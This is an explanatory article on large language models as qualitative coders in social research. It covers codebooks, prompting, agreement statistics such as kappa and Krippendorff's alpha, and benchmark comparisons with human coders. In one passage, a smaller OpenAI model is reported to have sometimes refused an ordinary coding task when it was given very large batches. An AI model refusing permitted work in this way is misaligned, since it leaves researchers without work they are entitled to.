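# Large language models as qualitative coders in social research: can they replace or assist people, and are their judgements objective?

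## What qualitative coding is and how a language model does it

Qualitative coding means assigning passages of text to categories, or codes, that record what the passages mean for a research question. Sociologists code interviews, political scientists code speeches and party manifestos, and communication researchers code news stories and social media posts. Coding turns text into data that researchers can count, compare or use to build an argument. For most of the method's history, people coded by hand, with some help from word lists and statistical classifiers. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in response to written instructions. Social scientists disagree about whether these models can replace human coders, should only assist them, or have no place in interpretation.

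Some researchers use "coding" to mean interpreting material and arriving at labels, while others use it to mean attaching labels that already exist, as McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*.

### One passage, coded two ways

Suppose a researcher interviews care workers about their hours, and one of them says:

> "The rota goes up on the app at ten at night, so I've stopped looking before bed. My sister says I should complain. But Denise always sorts me out when my boy's ill, so I keep quiet and do the shift."

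In deductive coding, the researcher fixes a codebook before coding starts. It lists the codes, with a definition of each, rules for applying it and usually some examples. For this study it might hold five codes: short notice (the worker learns of her hours late, or the employer changes them), complaint (the worker has raised a problem with the employer), co-worker support, supervisor support, and caring duties. The passage falls under caring duties because it mentions a sick child. Complaint does not apply, because the sister wants a complaint but nobody has made one. Short notice is harder to judge, because the worker says what time the rota appears but not how many days ahead it runs. Denise could be a colleague or the boss, so it is also unclear which support code would apply. The coder has to decide, and a careful researcher then adds a rule to the codebook so that the next coder decides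 the same way.

Inductive coding starts without such a list, and the researcher develops codes from the texts. A first reading might yield labels close to the worker's own words, such as "keeping the app out of the evening" or "Denise sorts me out". After twenty interviews the researcher may notice that workers who depend on personal favours seldom object to their hours, and may group several labels under a theme such as "favours buy silence". No worker has said this outright. The psychologists Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, call such underlying meaning latent and the surface meaning of the words semantic. They also regard deductive and inductive analysis as the ends of a continuum, because nobody reads without some prior theory. A team can also use both in one project by developing codes inductively on a few interviews, writing them up as a codebook and applying it deductively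 to the rest.

### Coding as measurement, coding as interpretation

Content analysis treats coding as a form of measurement. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff defines its goal as making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" (quoted in Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*). *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers define categories, from theory where possible, write a codebook and draw a random sample of documents. Two or more coders label the whole sample, and the researchers use a statistic to measure how far the coders agree. Only if agreement is high enough do they move on to a much larger sample, which they use to estimate how common each code is. When coders disagree, researchers look for a problem to fix, most often a vague definition.

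Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis treats the researcher's own standpoint as part of how themes come about, so a second person who read the care worker differently would not prove the first wrong. Coding is open, with no coding frame, and themes come at the end of the analysis. In the kind of content analysis just described, themes come near the beginning, and Braun and Clarke's *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis* describes them as inputs to the coding rather than outputs. Braun and Clarke call the demand for demonstrated coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" within their approach. *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients in Jordan whom doctors had refused antibiotics, used reflexive thematic analysis. One researcher led the coding. A second read six early transcripts and discussed them with the first, but not to verify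 the codes or settle disagreements, and the team calculated no agreement statistic.

Much research falls between these positions. Braun and Clarke describe a middle group of methods, common in applied policy work, in which a team shares a codebook to work faster and stay organised but does not measure agreement. In human-computer interaction, McDonald and colleagues found that only about one in nine qualitative papers from 2016 to 2018 reported a statistic for agreement between coders. Both traditions include deductive and inductive work. A content analyst may derive categories from the texts and then test whether others can apply them, and a reflexive researcher may use an existing theory to interpret interviews.

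A content analyst can learn from a good agreement score that a model is fit for use on a given codebook, but a reflexive researcher learns very little from the same score. Reflexive researchers' objections to using models, above all that a machine cannot interpret, are mostly arguments of principle.

### The cost of hand coding

Much of the interest in using models is in the time and money they could save. When Chew and colleagues coded samples from four sets of texts by hand, they spent between 72 and 144 seconds on each document. At the faster rate, coding 100,000 tweets would take one person 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, and content analysis calls for at least part of that work to be done twice.

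Human coders and language models differ even more in price per label than in hours. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an experiment on detecting hate speech in TikTok comments, workers from the online platform Prolific labelled 5,000 items for $416, or about eight cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four variables costs about $337 with a mid-priced model, and under $50 if each request includes 25 tweets and all four variables. At the Prolific rate, paying people to make the same 400,000 judgements would cost about $33,000.

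These comparisons can understate the cost of both human and machine coding. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which had people and models judge whether "they" meant one person or several, paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. But the study used only the answers of the workers it retained, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. It also argues against treating a provider's price list as the cost of machine annotation, and notes that running models on a university's own cluster would have cost more. A price per label also leaves out the hours a researcher spends writing the codebook and checking the results, which do not shrink much when a model does the coding and may well grow.

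### From codebook to label

A model coder is a large language model that a researcher prompts to assign codes to texts. *Scaling hermeneutics* (Dunivin, 2025) describes the procedure in detail, drawing on a project about how the New York Times has portrayed the scholar and activist W.E.B. Du Bois. The project used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now old, but more recent projects follow much the same steps.

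The first step is to prepare the codebook, which usually needs rewriting for a model. Human coders learn much of what a code means by talking to each other, but a model has only the written definition. One of Dunivin's codes marked passages in which academics engage with Du Bois's legacy. Under the title "Academic Repute" it worked well for people, but GPT-4 kept applying it to passages about Du Bois's own standing as an academic. Several new definitions did not help, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did. Using a model also exposes gaps in the codebook early. Chew and colleagues note that human teams make informal decisions about hard cases that do not always reach the final codebook.

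The researcher then builds the codebook into a prompt, the text the model responds to. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models code texts from 14 political science studies. Their prompt template had seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, the category definitions, the classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. For the care workers, the prompt might give the model the role of a qualitative coder, define short notice, and state that a rota posted late in the evening counts as short notice whatever day the shift falls on. It might then ask for a one-sentence reason followed by the word "Decision" and a 1 or a 0.

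Software sends the texts to the model, normally one at a time and with the same instructions each time. Dunivin put the task description in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and each passage in the user prompt, which holds the material to work on. Each of the nine codes had its own prompt, because agreement with the human labels fell when GPT-4 had to handle the whole codebook at once. Pipal and colleagues found that nearly all published work codes one text for one variable per request, which means 400,000 requests for 100,000 texts and four variables. Newer models may not need such separate requests. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets in a single request, and asking for ten variables at once did little harm except with the smallest OpenAI model. However, tweets are shorter than Dunivin's paragraph-length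 passages.

Settings have to stay the same throughout the run, and the one researchers mention most is temperature. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next pieces of text, and temperature changes the shape of that distribution. Near zero, the model almost always produces the most probable continuation; at higher values the answers vary more. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) recommends a temperature of zero or close to it for applying codes. It also recommends reaching the model through a program rather than a chat window, because chat services often hide the temperature and set it somewhere in the middle. Even at zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the answers. Some models don't let researchers choose the temperature, including two of the OpenAI models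 in the experiments by Pipal and colleagues, which run only at 1.

The model returns text, which a script has to turn into data. In the care worker example, the script would look for the word "Decision", read the digit after it and enter that digit in a table, with a row for the passage and a column for the code. Many projects now ask for the answer in JSON, a standard format that software can read directly. This step can fail, as it did when Pipal and colleagues put 250 or more tweets into a request. The two OpenAI models returned many answers that the script could not parse, and the smaller one sometimes refused the task. The researcher needs a rule for such cases, because recording an unreadable answer as "code absent" would quietly lower the count of every code.

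The model, its version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for reading the answer make up a configuration. It makes sense to attribute a set of labels to the configuration rather than to the model by name, because rewording the prompt can change some of the labels.

Inductive work needs a different kind of prompt. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) gave the model the respondents' side of 15 randomly chosen interviews and asked it to design a codebook of at most six categories, each with up to five subcodes. The instructions required the codebook to be precise enough for a second coder to apply alone. Coding was a separate task with its own prompt.

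### Sole coder, second coder, assistant, judge

Researchers give models several roles, and a model's role may change during a project. In the workflow that Chew and colleagues propose, the model first helps to develop the codebook. The researchers have it apply a draft to uncoded documents, read its codes and reasons, and revise the definitions it misapplies. The model then serves as a second coder. It labels a small sample that at least one person also labels, and the researchers compare the results. If the model does no worse than people, it codes the remaining documents alone. Its mistakes then go straight into the data, without a human partner who might catch them.

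A model used as an assistant supports coding that people still control. It may suggest codes or help pick out the texts that most need a human reader. Nakamura and colleagues propose running several models on the same texts and sending people the cases on which the models disagree. A project can also divide the codebook between models and people. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) recommends giving twelve codes to models and fifteen to people, and for sixteen more, using the model's confidence to choose which cases a person sees.

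An LLM judge rates or compares texts or answers instead of assigning codes itself. For instance, a researcher might prompt it to choose between two codings of the care worker's passage. A model might apply a codebook well but still be a poor judge of other people's coding, so good results in one role are weak evidence of how well it will perform in another.

### Reliability, validity and the gold standard

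Reliability is how far repeated or independent codings of the same text agree. Validity is how far the labels capture the concept the researcher wants to measure. It is easy to achieve reliability without validity. For example, a rule that assigns the label "short notice" wherever the word "rota" occurs will give the same result every time, but it will also mislabel a worker's comment that she is very happy with her rota. Nakamura and colleagues describe a lasting tension between reliability and validity, because mechanical rules are easy to repeat but tend to lose the concept, while rules that rely more on the reader's judgement stay closer to it but are harder to repeat.

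Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, separates three kinds of reliability. Stability means that one coder gets the same result when repeating their own work. Replicability means that different coders, working independently and using only the same written instructions, arrive at the same codes. Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard. He ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest, but prefers replicability because trusted standards are rarely available. Running the same model configuration twice tests only stability.

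Evaluations of model coders still mostly measure accuracy by comparing the model's labels with human labels that are treated as correct, called the gold standard. Dunivin's gold standard consisted of 111 passages that two people had coded separately before settling their remaining disagreements by discussion. In the experiments by Pipal and colleagues, two trained research assistants labelled the tweets, and their disagreements were adjudicated. If a model disagrees with the gold standard, the model may be wrong, the human label may be wrong, or the passage may allow both readings, as it does with Denise.

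### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages on which two coders give the same answer. It has a well-known flaw. If a code is rare, two coders who hardly ever use it will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they recognise the same passages. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

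A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Take 100 passages and a rare code:

| | Second coder applies it | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder applies it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First coder does not | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The coders agree on 1 + 91 = 92 passages, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each uses the code on 5% of passages. If they did so at random, both would apply it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16.

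In real projects, percentage agreement can be high while kappa is low. One of Dunivin's codes was for passages in which an activist organisation engages with Du Bois's legacy. The gold standard had 11 such passages and GPT-4 marked 6. Agreement was 90% and kappa was 0.30, and the published counts imply that only three passages were on both lists. Nakamura and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two coders. Their three human coders had 90% agreement on commercial issues and 88% on fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.37 for commercial issues and 0.73 for fiscal policy.

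Some methodologists blame kappa itself for such low scores. Chew and colleagues describe a "high agreement, low reliability" paradox and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to about 0.91 for the table above. Dunivin objects that AC1 rewards coders for agreeing that a code is absent. The objection seems right for rare codes. Each coder in the table found five passages, but they had only one in common, so a score of 0.91 would mislead a researcher who wanted those passages. Kappa is also unstable when a code is rare. If the second coder changed a single label so that the two shared two passages instead of one, kappa would double to about 0.33.

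There is no natural threshold for a good score. On a much-cited scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect, but McDonald and colleagues point out that its creators called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's convention for alpha is stricter: it requires at least 0.800, and values from 0.667 up to that level support only tentative conclusions.

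Standard kappa is also designed for texts that each get one label, but the care worker's passage could have several. One coder might assign short notice, caring duties and co-worker support, while another, who mistakes Denise for the boss, assigns short notice, caring duties and supervisor support. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) explains that standard coefficients treat such partial overlap as complete disagreement. With Jaccard similarity, it counts as partial agreement. The score is the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number of different codes either assigned, here 2 / 4 = 0.5, and researchers usually average it over all texts. Codes that neither coder used are left out, so agreeing on their absence doesn't raise the score. However, Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance agreement, so two coders who put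 "caring duties" on almost every text would score well even if they used little discernment.

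## How closely models agree with human coders on a fixed codebook

Most evidence on model coders comes from agreement studies, which compare a model's labels with human ones. Many reuse material from a published project. For example, *A Practical Guide and Case Study on How to Instruct LLMs* (2025) reuses material from an influential study of environmental communication.

The design tests only whether a particular model configuration could stand in for a particular team on a particular codebook. To judge that, researchers also need to know how well people agree with each other on the same texts. A kappa of 0.6 between model and human is poor if two people reach 0.9, but good if they reach only 0.5. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) that several published evaluations omit the figure for human agreement.

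### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The earliest results were mixed. Xiao and colleagues had a GPT-3-generation model apply two linguistic codes to children's questions, and it reached a kappa of 0.61 on one and 0.38 on the other.

Chew and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 documents from each of four public datasets: Donald Trump's tweets, BBC news articles, texts that dispute climate science, and reports on water quality in Ukraine. They also coded the documents themselves to compare the model's agreement with the published labels to their own. On the news articles, which each belong to one of five topics such as sport or business, the model agreed with the published labels more closely than the team did (Gwet's AC1 of 0.85 against 0.76). On the climate texts, which had 28 codes, the model agreed with them slightly less than the team did (0.59 against 0.65).

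On nine of the 13 codes for tweets, GPT-3.5's AC1 was at least 0.76 and close to the human figure. However, it applied six of those nine codes to fewer than one tweet in ten, and AC1 tends to be high when a code is rare. Three of the four codes it failed on look like the easiest in the codebook: whether a tweet contains a hashtag, an @ sign, or a word in capitals. People hardly ever disagreed about these, with AC1 between 0.93 and 1.00. The model scored 0.18 on hashtags, 0.58 on @ signs and 0.36 on capitals, and in one tweet it wrongly reported a hashtag on the word "Lowest". These failures probably occur because language models process text in chunks rather than character by character, and a few lines of ordinary code would do these three checks better.

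GPT-4 agreed with human coders much more closely than GPT-3.5 did on Dunivin's codes for newspaper passages about W.E.B. Du Bois. With the codebook rewritten for the model, GPT-4's kappa was 0.60 or more on eight of the nine codes. GPT-3.5's kappa averaged 0.34 with the same prompts.

| What the code marks | Two human coders | GPT-4, original codebook | GPT-4, rewritten codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
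| An object or institution named after Du Bois | 0.94 | 1.00 | not rewritten |
| Du Bois listed with others as a symbol of an era or culture | 0.86 | 0.79 | not rewritten |
| A specific work by Du Bois | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Du Bois as an activist | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Du Bois as a scholar | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Academics engaging with his legacy | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Social or political advocacy by anyone | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
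| Du Bois's work with organisations | 0.69 | 0.60 | not rewritten |
| Activists engaging with his legacy | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

*Cohen's kappa on 111 passages. The GPT-4 columns compare the model with the gold standard.*

GPT-4 beat the human figure on two codes and fell short of it on seven. Even these scores may be too high, because Dunivin revised the definitions by checking GPT-4's answers against the same 111 passages that then supplied the final scores. With the original codebook, only three codes reached 0.60. Clearer definitions must account for some of the improvement, but some may come from fitting the wording to those passages, and there is no way to tell how much without a fresh sample. Dunivin acknowledges the risk and suggests using one part of the gold standard to revise the codebook and the other to test it. The preprint, *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin,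 2024), presented the results as the first conclusive evidence that models can code as well as people. In the 2025 version, Dunivin is more cautious and warns readers not to take the study as a blanket endorsement.

### Long articles and short posts

Than, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models a harder task. Students had hand coded 1,253 articles from American news magazines for a project on how the press covered rising economic inequality. The articles averaged over 1,000 words. The coding guide ran to 14 pages, mostly because an article can be about inequality without using the word. For example, one article mentioned yachts in one place and welfare in another, and readers had to connect the two themselves.

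The team tested GPT-4 and three open models, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which researchers can run on their own machines. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it isn't comparable with kappa. The best score was 0.83 for separating relevant articles from irrelevant ones, and 0.77 for the subtler task of identifying articles on inequality. GPT-4 usually scored highest, but seldom by more than 0.03.

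The models coded inequality about as well with no definition as with one taken from the coding guide, which suggests that they relied largely on a notion of inequality learned in training. That notion happened to be close to the researchers' own. A researcher who uses a familiar word in an unusual sense can't rely on such a match, as Dunivin found with "Academic Repute". Worked examples didn't reliably help either. Gemma 2's score on the inequality task fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when the prompt included two complete articles with their correct labels, perhaps because the prompt had become too long for the model.

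In most agreement studies, a model can at best match human coders, because their codes are treated as the correct answers. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, avoided this limit by using a task with a known answer. The task was to identify which of two main parties a politician belonged to from a single tweet. For the American part of the study, three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields labelled the same 500 tweets as GPT-4. GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, while the experts averaged 83.0% and their majority answer was right 86.0% of the time.

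Some of these tweets required a lot of inference. One marked Down Syndrome Awareness Month and said how much people with the condition contribute to their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowdworkers thought its author was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and, when asked why, mentioned the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg says that explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, but the correct answer still depended on something the tweet left unsaid.

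The result's implications for coding are less clear. A politician's party is a matter of record, but no record could settle whether the care worker's remark about Denise counts as supervisor support. A classifier that only counts words scored 79.2%, not far behind the experts, so much of the information must lie in word associations, which language models are very good at using. The American tweets also date from the 2020 campaign, well before GPT-4's release, so some may have been in its training data. Törnberg's study does show that models can sometimes handle implied meaning, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would beat experts at applying a researcher's own concept.

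### The humanitarian benchmark

In April 2026, Marston and colleagues compared 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic transcripts in which refugees answer a question about needs that aid has not met in their camp. The researchers specified each speaker's main need and way of talking, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text. They avoided real interviews because the interviewees had not consented to this use. Each transcript got one of the codebook's nine codes, based on the speaker's primary need. The codes were food, medical treatment, physical safety, income, education, water and sanitation, inclusivity (which covers discrimination), other needs, and unrelated answers.

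Two experienced coders disagreed on only eight of the 150 transcripts (an alpha of 0.938), and a lead researcher settled those eight to complete the gold standard. Each of the 46 model configurations coded every transcript seven times, and its most frequent answer counted. Thirty-two configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80 against the gold standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.922. GPT-oss-120b scored 0.876, which matters to aid organisations that cannot send interviews to an outside company, because it is an open-weight model that they can run on their own hardware.

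Marston and colleagues conclude that several models are about as reliable as experienced human coders, which is slightly generous on these figures. The two coders agreed on nearly 95% of transcripts before adjudication, so each must match the gold standard at least that often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it 92.6% of the time. The same caution applies to Dunivin's table, since two coders who build a gold standard together will each agree with it more than they agreed with each other.

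Models agreed more closely with human coders when they reasoned before answering. Turning on Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional reasoning mode raised its score from 0.651 to 0.838, from unusable to reliable by Krippendorff's convention. Stronger models gained less, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 0.815 to 0.853. Dunivin had found a similar effect with GPT-4, whose mean kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.68 when the prompt asked for a justification before the code.

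The human coders had also rated how relevant every other category was to each transcript, so the researchers could distinguish near misses from codes with no basis in the transcript. They examined 14 models that had reached 0.80, using the best configuration of each. When these models were wrong, they had usually picked a need that the speaker stressed but that was not the main one. Baseless codes made up between 0.1% and 3.6% of their answers. The share was far higher for weaker models, at 44.7% for Mistral Large 3. Keywords seem to have triggered some of these codes, such as "education" for transcripts that merely mentioned children.

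The benchmark is probably an easier test than real fieldwork. All the transcripts are in English, and each was written around a main need chosen in advance, which may be why the human coders agreed so well. Kobo, the organisation behind the study, builds AI coding into its own data collection software, though it published the results for all 46 configurations, including the bad ones.

### Codebooks that people find difficult

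*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used texts on which people agree much less. It also compared each model with one human coder at a time and averaged the results, which is fairer to the model than a comparison with an adjudicated standard. On one older dataset, with its original detailed codebook, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders at an alpha of about 0.44, close to the 0.45 at which those coders had agreed with each other. On another dataset, GPT-5.5 reached 0.64 with the original labels and Opus 4.6 reached 0.67, while human coders recruited for the study reached 0.46. Less capable models did not consistently do as well.

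So the better models matched or beat people on these datasets. But an alpha of 0.44 is far below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. A model that matches human coders on such a codebook has the same measurement problem they do, so it may be more sensible to rewrite the codebook than to treat the match as a success.

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, a 2026 survey of software engineering research, shows that a model's measured agreement can depend a lot on which person it is compared with. Two people and a model sorted 88 papers into 22 categories according to the problem each paper addresses. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.624. The model's kappa ranged from 0.640 to 0.801 depending on the human coder, so it agreed with each person more than they agreed with each other. When they coded the kind of stance each paper takes towards its research, the model's kappa with the people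 was between 0.588 and 0.679, below the 0.680 between the two people.

### Which codes and texts suit a model

The studies support only part of the plausible expectation that models do well with concrete codes, few categories and short texts, but struggle when meaning is abstract or implied.

The best evidence is on concreteness. GPT-4 found passages about prizes and buildings named after Du Bois without help. In the humanitarian benchmark, medical treatment caused a disproportionate share of errors for only three of the 14 models and food for six, but physical safety did so for at least 13. Marston and colleagues suggest that people who fear violence or face discrimination often describe what happened to them without naming the problem, sometimes because naming it would be dangerous. This is plausible but doesn't explain all their results, since at least ten models also had trouble with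 water and sanitation, where problems are as concrete as a lack of food.

*Open Source LLMs and Latent Concepts in Political Analysis* tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 on an abstract code, the group of people a policy is aimed at. The models applied it to descriptions of algorithms in use at US federal agencies. They disagreed with human coders in 21.7% to over 40% of cases, depending on the prompt and settings. Both models are small by current standards, and newer ones might do better.

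Two results don't fit a simple rule that models do worse on more abstract codes. GPT-4 excelled at coding Törnberg's tweets, which were full of implied meaning. It also scored 0.79 on Dunivin's code for passages that list Du Bois as a symbol of an era, though that code sounds as abstract as any. The Du Bois passages contain a visible cue, a list of famous names. The tweets relied on public knowledge about American politics, which will appear many times in a model's training data. A refugee's hint about a dangerous neighbour offers neither a visible cue nor widely published background. It may therefore be more useful to ask what a coder has to know, and whether that knowledge is in the passage or in widely published text, than to ask how abstract the code is.

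Error audits also suggest more specific problems. Marston and colleagues cite work by Jennings and colleagues on medical education transcripts, in which GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.71. Its errors included reading too much into tone, losing track of meaning from one part of a transcript to the next, and confusing hypothetical events with real ones. In the care worker's interview, a model making the last error might apply the code "complaint" because her sister thinks she should complain.

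The number of categories seems to matter less. GPT-3.5 did much better with five news topics than with 28 climate claims, but people also found the claims harder to code, and many of those codes overlap in meaning. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* used 22 categories, and the model still agreed with each human coder better than the coders agreed with each other. Than and colleagues got middling scores with only two categories at each step.

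The evidence on text length is thin because none of these studies varied length while holding the code constant. Than and colleagues' long articles were difficult to code, but they were also the texts in which evidence for a code could be scattered over several pages. GPT-3.5 agreed better with the published labels on BBC articles than on paragraphs about climate, the opposite of what we would expect if length were the main obstacle.

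How well people agree on a code is sometimes a better guide to a model's performance than any of these features. In Dunivin's table, the two codes on which the human coders agreed least were also GPT-4's two worst, and the code on which they agreed most was its best. A team that has measured its own agreement on each code can therefore roughly predict where a model will perform poorly. There are exceptions, such as hashtags, which were easy for people but very hard for GPT-3.5. The reverse happened with the Ukrainian water reports, where Chew and colleagues' own coding for "environmental problems" barely agreed with the published labels (AC1 was 0.23), while the model's AC1 was 0.64. The codebook was brief and the subject technical, which may have hurt newcomers to the project more than the model. Human agreement therefore does not replace testing the model on a hand-coded sample.

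### When the human labels are wrong, and when errors are lopsided

One tweet in Chew and colleagues' sample concerned a ruling on DACA, the US programme for people who arrived in the country illegally as children. Neither human coder marked it as a reference to immigration, but GPT-3.5 did. The model's answer counted as an error, and Chew and colleagues only noticed that it was defensible because they read the model's explanation. A disagreement lowers the agreement score whether the model has misread the text or corrected the coders. To tell which has happened, someone has to judge the disputed labels without knowing who produced them, as the experts in *Agreement Is Not Quality* did.

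Researchers can also revise the human labels after looking at the model's, but the revised labels are no longer an independent standard. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when a user pushes them, uses the human labels from both before and after such a revision, so a reader can check whether it moved them closer to the models' labels. Six model coders, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, apply a fixed codebook and must support every code with a verbatim quotation. The codebook's author and two trained students coded 50 of the transcripts without help. The author then followed written rules to adjudicate their labels against the points on which the models had split.

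A high score can also hide systematic errors. In the humanitarian benchmark, six of the 14 models were weak at recognising discrimination. They tended to code it as a need for whatever service the person had been denied, so someone turned away from a clinic because of her religion would count as needing medical treatment. The direction of this error matters more than the ranking of individual models, which is uncertain because only 19 transcripts dealt with discrimination and a difference of about three transcripts separated a strong rating from a weak one.

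Suppose an aid agency uses a model to code 1,000 interviews, 100 of which are mainly about discrimination. The model miscodes 40 of those 100 as medical treatment and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the human coders on 96% of the interviews but understates discrimination by 40%, so the agency may send more medicine to a clinic that is still turning people away. If the 40 errors had been spread evenly across the codes, with about as many interviews wrongly added to each code as removed from it, the totals would hardly have changed.

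## Judging models when human coders disagree

Suppose three trained coders have to decide whether the care worker's remark about Denise counts as co-worker or supervisor support. If two choose co-worker support and one chooses supervisor support, a model's score depends on which coder a researcher compares it with. All three could also agree and be wrong. Coders usually train together, and these three might have picked up a habit of treating anyone the worker calls by her first name as a colleague. If Denise were in fact the supervisor, a model that correctly coded supervisor support would score lower for disagreeing with them.

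Researchers have tried two ways of judging a model when human coders disagree. One is to test whether the model agrees with a group of coders as much as a typical member does. The other is to have an outside expert compare human and model coding without knowing which is which.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test meant to show whether using a model is at least as good a choice as recruiting another person when a researcher needs more labels. The test needs at least three people to label the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough.

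Take three coders, Ana, Ben and Carla. The researcher sets Ana aside and checks how well she and the model each match Ben and Carla. If Ben, Carla and the model all applied a code to a passage but Ana didn't, the model did better on that passage. If Ana and the model match the others equally well, the passage counts in favour of both. This gives two proportions: the share of passages on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the model. The model beats Ana if a significance test supports

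model's share > Ana's share − ε

where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The researcher then does the same with Ben and Carla set aside in turn, and corrects for having run several significance tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders, which here means two of the three.

Suppose Ana did better on 12 of 100 passages, the model did better on 8, and they tied on 80. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%. Ana was slightly closer to her colleagues, but the model still counts as beating her with ε at 0.15 (p is about 0.008 before the correction), though not with ε at 0.10 (p is about 0.09).

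Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are otherwise trained and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, partly because expert time costs the most. In their data, nearly every model passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could get almost any verdict.

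With these suggested margins, they tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some type of prompt. The dataset closest to social research consists of yes-or-no questions about how news articles frame climate change, answered by four annotators with backgrounds in social and political science. Four of the six models, including GPT-4o, beat all four annotators. Results were more mixed for ratings of the emotional support that chatbots and people had offered queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, but every model failed on four of the ten questions about each reply, so a pass on a whole codebook can hide failures on particular codes. Calderon and colleagues note that the questions models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

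A pass also doesn't mean that the labels are good. GPT-4o passed on a task with 16 kinds of relation between words, although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. The human coders agreed with each other on only a third of the items. A researcher could exploit this by recruiting weak coders, so Calderon and colleagues want every study to report how well its human coders agreed. Imbalanced labels can also help a model pass. When experts rated summaries for consistency, they gave the top score 89% of the time, and a small Mistral model passed largely because it also gave mostly top scores. A model that never applied a rare code could pass for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

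The test's main weakness is that the human coders remain the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's answer. If the majority shares a bias, a model with the same bias will do well, and one that corrects it may fail the test.

### Replacing one coder in a panel

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving all three of the original researchers, drops the requirement that the same people label every text. It draws random panels of three human labels per text, replaces one label in each panel with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the allowed drop is 0.04. The model passes if the data show with enough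 confidence that the drop is smaller than that.

Omar and colleagues applied the method to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with the standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one type of prompt. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. On one dataset about loneliness, people agreed at an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model lowered alpha to 0.61 at best.

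Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts on one image dataset because its correct labels were known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, since their average accuracy here was 94%. The test doesn't help when coders are biased, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect errors the model shares with people.

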